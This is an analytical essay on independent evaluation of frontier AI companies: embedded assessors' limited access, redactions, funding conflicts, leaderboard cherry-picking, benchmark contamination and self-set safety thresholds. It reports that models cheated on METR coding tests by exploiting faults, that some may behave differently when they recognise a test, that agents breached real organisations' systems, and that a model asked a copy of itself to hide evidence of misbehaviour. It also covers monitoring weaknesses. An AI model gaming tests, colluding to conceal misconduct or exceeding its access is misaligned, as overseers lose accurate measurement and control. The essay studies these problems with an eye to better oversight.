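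At OpenAI in 2026, the researchers saw more than before but could tell the public less about what was withheld. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had been freer to do so in some earlier evaluations. After METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, for example, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected METR's conclusions.

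Some of this secrecy was justified, because a full description of the weaknesses would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit them. The pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why nobody independent confirmed the repairs. OpenAI could have invited the same two researchers back for a few days without publishing anything more.

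METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic a few months earlier, at the suggestion of an Anthropic employee. One of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several weaknesses too. METR (2026) later published more detailed findings. One was that agents could sometimes have started running without authorisation if they had known details of the monitoring that would have been hard for them to guess.

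### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice. Six people for four months | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, before publishing what employees have told it |
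| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. A second study, of monitoring, depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
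| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

This access falls well short of an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule is likely to deter the people an assessor most needs to hear from, such as an engineer whose manager has dismissed a concern.

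OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. AI companies also worry that assessors will take their secrets to rivals. That could justify screening the assessors and keeping their laptops on the premises. It is a weaker reason to control whom they talk to, since OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from the report.

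Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements but noticed that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Illinois's bill would require an auditor to check this.

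Some of the terms protect the assessors and are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

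Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This matters most for the internal-only models, which Transluce is not allowed to write about publicly. The public knows least about these models, and they may already be doing work inside the company. The committee is supposed to be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is not a public authority, so a government would learn about a serious problem only if someone chose to share it.

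### Anthropic, Google and the right to leave quietly

Anthropic has given its embedded evaluators more access than OpenAI has, but the first evaluator it chose has a conflict of interest. In September it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. Accenture also has an arrangement to help other companies adopt Anthropic's products, so a harsh report could put both pieces of business at risk. NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not mention the conflict.

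Anthropic defended the payment as necessary because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluators, according to CNBC (2026). It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money. METR already reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports about itself and lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. A reviewer can find gaps in a company's reasoning this way but still depends on the company for many of the facts.

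Google's main contribution in this period was joining an assessment with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

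None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But they could redact confidential information, and before approving the release of any of it, a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Another company could therefore have pulled out after receiving a worrying private report, and readers would not have known it took part. New York's employers can suppress a bad audit in much the same way, so in both cases the published results may look better than the full set.

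### Does it help to refuse payment?

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious source of pressure to please a company in order to be reappointed. It is well funded from other sources. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

But METR cannot evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, the METR employee who told California senators about "soft pressure", explained that evaluators want companies to keep working with them. METR has also disclosed that access to non-public models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. An evaluator that charges nothing can therefore face much the same pressure as an auditor who depends on fees.

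METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that the need for good relations with companies had influenced its decision to let them leave quietly and had made it less willing to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful editor might cut such claims, but if METR applies a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, a report could be too kind to the companies even though every sentence in it is true.

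The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how dependent even a well-funded evaluator can become on the company it is investigating. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI invited two employees of the evaluator METR and an outside researcher to investigate. It first offered them two days on site, then gave them six, to study about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

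Three people could not read all that, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, called the result a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free credits for the work, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

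METR could have afforded the credits, which cost less than 1% of the money it had just raised. Paying for them would have removed one favour from the relationship, but would not have given the investigators more time on site or a tool they trusted. OpenAI may also have had good security reasons not to let them feed its internal records to a competitor's model.

Other ties come from past or possible future business. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine the controls on them. California's AB 1405 will forbid auditors to evaluate their own earlier work, but it might not cover this case. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's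 assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Employees who talk to evaluators may also face pressure. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for, in the company's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and no independent party has established who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals could make embedded evaluators less effective, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

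This is good evidence of pressure and restricted access, but there is no comparable evidence that an evaluator has reported something false or withheld a serious finding to please a developer. Some of the published findings were clearly unwelcome, including the weaknesses in both companies' monitoring and the conclusion that agents could start unauthorised operations.

That is only modestly reassuring, because nobody has run the kind of check that would reveal distorted findings. In Gujarat, a second team exposed the auditors' false readings by measuring the same chimneys. An equivalent check for AI would have two evaluators test the same model with equal access and time, one chosen by the developer and the other by a public body. Two reports might differ for innocent reasons, such as a different choice of tests, so someone would have to repeat the comparison many times. Such a study would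 be much easier to run if the state assigned auditors, as California has suggested it might.

### When a test reaches real companies

Even an evaluator that isn't lenient can do damage if its tests are badly configured. To find out whether a model can hack, testers have it attack computers that should be isolated from other people's systems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

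ITPro identified Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and noted that several statements about the incidents had referred to the firm. If ITPro is right, Irregular made the immediate mistake. But a developer that publishes such a statement has an interest in drawing attention to its contractor, so the statements should not settle who was to blame.

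The developers also had responsibilities. They built the models and allowed their use in hacking tests, so they had good reason to confirm that the targets were isolated before a test began and to monitor which systems the models accessed afterwards. Anthropic made its disclosure more than three months after the earliest of its tests. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on those claims.

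These incidents have little to do with capture, since Irregular had nothing to gain from letting its clients' models reach the open internet, but they show a risk of relying on a few specialists. If three competing developers use the same testing firm, one faulty set-up can cause trouble at all three. A faulty set-up is easier to guard against than a shallow inspection, which is hard to define in a contract. A developer can require someone other than the contractor to try to reach the internet from the test network, and start the test only after that attempt fails.

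## How AI developers and AI models can game tests

A properly isolated test run by an honest evaluator can still give a misleading score. The developer may have published only its best result, or trained the model on the test questions. The model may also reach a high score in a way the test's designers had ruled out. An AI model can exploit a weakness in a test without anyone at the AI company wanting it to, whereas Southern Water's staff chose to empty the pipes before the sampler came.

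### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Over three months shortly before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 versions, Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

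Luck alone makes this worthwhile. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, but a company that could publish only the 1,069 would profit from it. For identical copies,

expected best score = true score + *m* × standard error,

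where *m* is about 0.6 for two copies, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. A 20-point margin implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 copies would look about 20 points better than it was.

Real versions of a model differ in quality, so picking the top scorer also helps a company find a better model. Users benefit if the company releases that version, but the Arena did not guarantee that the company would. Versions of the same model also tend to get the same questions wrong, so luck affects the top score less. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions might be equivalent to five to 19 independent ones.

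Outsiders don't know how many versions a company tried or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen asked how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. On a different leaderboard, the third-ranked model's lead would no longer be convincing if its developer had tried as few as three versions. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tested anything in private.

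Developers also collect the questions that Arena users ask their models. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and thought the Arena showed its models too rarely. That is a reason to check their account of the Arena's policies, but others could easily repeat the experiment with identical copies. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and cap private versions, perhaps at three per company at a time. Publishing every score would help more than the cap, because a company gains nothing from a lucky result if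 readers can also see the unlucky ones.

### When the answers are already public

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software projects. OpenAI created this version in 2024, then abandoned it in February 2026 and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public set |
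| Rise in the best scores | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Faulty tasks | At least 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited | About 30% of the whole set |

The 138 audited tasks were ones that an OpenAI model often failed, so faults are probably less common in the rest of the set. Many of the faulty tasks rejected correct answers, for instance because the hidden checks required a function name that wasn't in the instructions.

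Some models' training data also included the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on public code and the test's designers took their tasks from public code.

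The figures for SWE-bench Pro are odd in a similar way. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points to a score of 80.3%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had checks so loose that an incomplete fix would pass, which explains some of those points. Leaked answers may explain some of the rest.

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the choice, but OpenAI took more than four months to withdraw its recommendation. A late commenter in the discussion of that post reported that their own full audit had found between 15% and 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Such faults matter beyond marketing because, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, these results inform the company's safety decisions. Leaked answers make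 a model look more capable than it is, and tests that reject good answers make it look less capable, so the two faults can partly cancel out and produce a plausible but unreliable score.

A developer can also choose a favourable set-up, since a coding score depends partly on the hardware and on the software that connects the model to its tools. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reports that it reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own coding tool. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its scores accurately, but it can't show how the model would do with someone else's tool.

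### Thresholds a company sets for itself

AI companies want high scores on tests of usefulness, but a high score on a test of danger can force them to delay a product. Many developers have safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and specify the safeguards required at each threshold. The company usually writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and judges the results.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. One later threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, a new policy removed both the threshold and the commitment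 to pause. The replacement threshold is much higher, since a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to competition, arguing that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report a second reason: the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

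Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. But he also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company's honesty but concluded that it now offered "only statements of intent". Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected such complaints. He wrote in his post that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the policy itself that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He conceded that readers could easily have got a different impression.

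Health service targets suggest that penalties involve a trade-off. A company that loses nothing by admitting a model is dangerous has less reason to fudge the tests, but the admission then has less effect. Wales, which attached little penalty to missing its ambulance target, lowered the target when services kept missing it.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public report on risks every three to six months. An outsider must review a report only if the model is highly capable and the public version leaves out important information, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Since April, a trust that helps govern the company has also been able to ask for a review, and reviewers need its approval. Williams and Freund came to accept the new policy, though they still describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework".

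Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals. It can also pause without having promised to, as it did in September, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). But that pause followed incidents, and a threshold is meant to prompt action before an incident happens. The thresholds also keep changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the revisions strengthened oversight, but an outside auditor would struggle to hold a company to a standard that it can rewrite every few weeks.

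### Eleven hours or 270

The models themselves can also game tests by copying answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied answers from the software projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that when Cursor, which makes coding tools, blocked such copying, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has a competing model, but it found a similar drop in that model's score.

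In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model over 100 coding tasks, and counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

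| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If METR leaves them out, the rate is 50% (three out of six) and the horizon is 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours.

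How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software should count a cheat as a failure, but someone worried about what an AI agent could do against its owner's wishes might reasonably count finding a loophole as a skill. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well be correct, but the outside evaluator had to rely partly on the company's own numbers.

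METR also noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing "substantial situational awareness", which includes recognising that it may be in a test. METR did not say how often this happened. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, but a model might behave well only when it detects one. METR's observations don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol did this. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep the risk of sabotage by its models low, partly because future systems may be better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

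### What is new about a test that the subject can recognise

Much of this resembles older kinds of gaming. A company that knows the threshold can aim for it, as polluters did on monitored days, and if it holds the data, it can choose what to publish.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, but an AI developer may accidentally produce a model that games tests. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. If a shortcut passes the check, training makes the model more likely to take it, even though the developer would prefer honest work. OpenAI, for example, presumably did not want a model that cheated so much that nobody could measure it.

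Most remedies for capture, such as paying evaluators from a central fund, target people's motives and do not directly affect a model. Penalties on the developer can still help, because it controls the training and could spend more on finding and removing shortcuts.

Back-checks are also weaker for AI models. Gujarat's chimneys did not react to being measured, but an AI model may behave differently in tests, so two independent evaluators could both get the same wrong answer. Comparing their reports would reveal a lenient evaluator, but not an error that both had made.

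### Hidden tests, outside measurement and real use

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training a model on them or teaching it to fail a particular test for dangerous capabilities. But the questions may not stay secret after their first use. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question, as it does on Chatbot Arena. Secret questions are also harder to check for mistakes. Outsiders could look for faults in SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and outside checking by using each set of questions once and then publishing it. These measures don't prevent a model from recognising that a task is artificial, even if it has never seen the task before.

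Evaluators can learn more by examining how a model reached its answers than by looking only at its score, which would not have revealed the cheating that METR found. METR could study the model's unedited reasoning only because OpenAI gave it access. METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. Evaluators should also set their counting rule before they see any results. Otherwise, a company could advertise the 270-hour figure and give its safety committee the 11-hour figure.

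People usually need other AI systems to help them read thousands of pages of a model's reasoning, and these systems may be too easily persuaded. In an experiment reported in Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?*, AI auditors judged 150 borderline cases in which another AI system lacked the evidence to justify a decision. After that system explained itself without offering new evidence, the auditors changed an unfavourable verdict to a favourable one in 12% of cases. Reminding them to stay independent cut this to 4%. Auditors who heard no reply wrongly approved none of 25 cases, but there would be about a 4% chance of that result even if the true rate were 12%. This is one informal experiment, and forbidding replies would also prevent a developer's system from correcting an auditor's mistake.

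Checking models in real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. OpenAI monitors how its staff use its models, and it told METR about incidents in which a model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. But the company holds the records, and a check in real use may find a problem only after it has caused damage. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work. A regulator with the right to sample such logs at random would depend less on what the company chose to report.

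METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. One way to check for this is to plant known violations and count how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 90% of them and also finds nine real incidents, there were probably about ten. If it catches only 10% and finds the same nine, there were probably about 90. This estimate assumes that real violations are no harder to spot than planted ones, which would be false if a model had learned to hide its misbehaviour.
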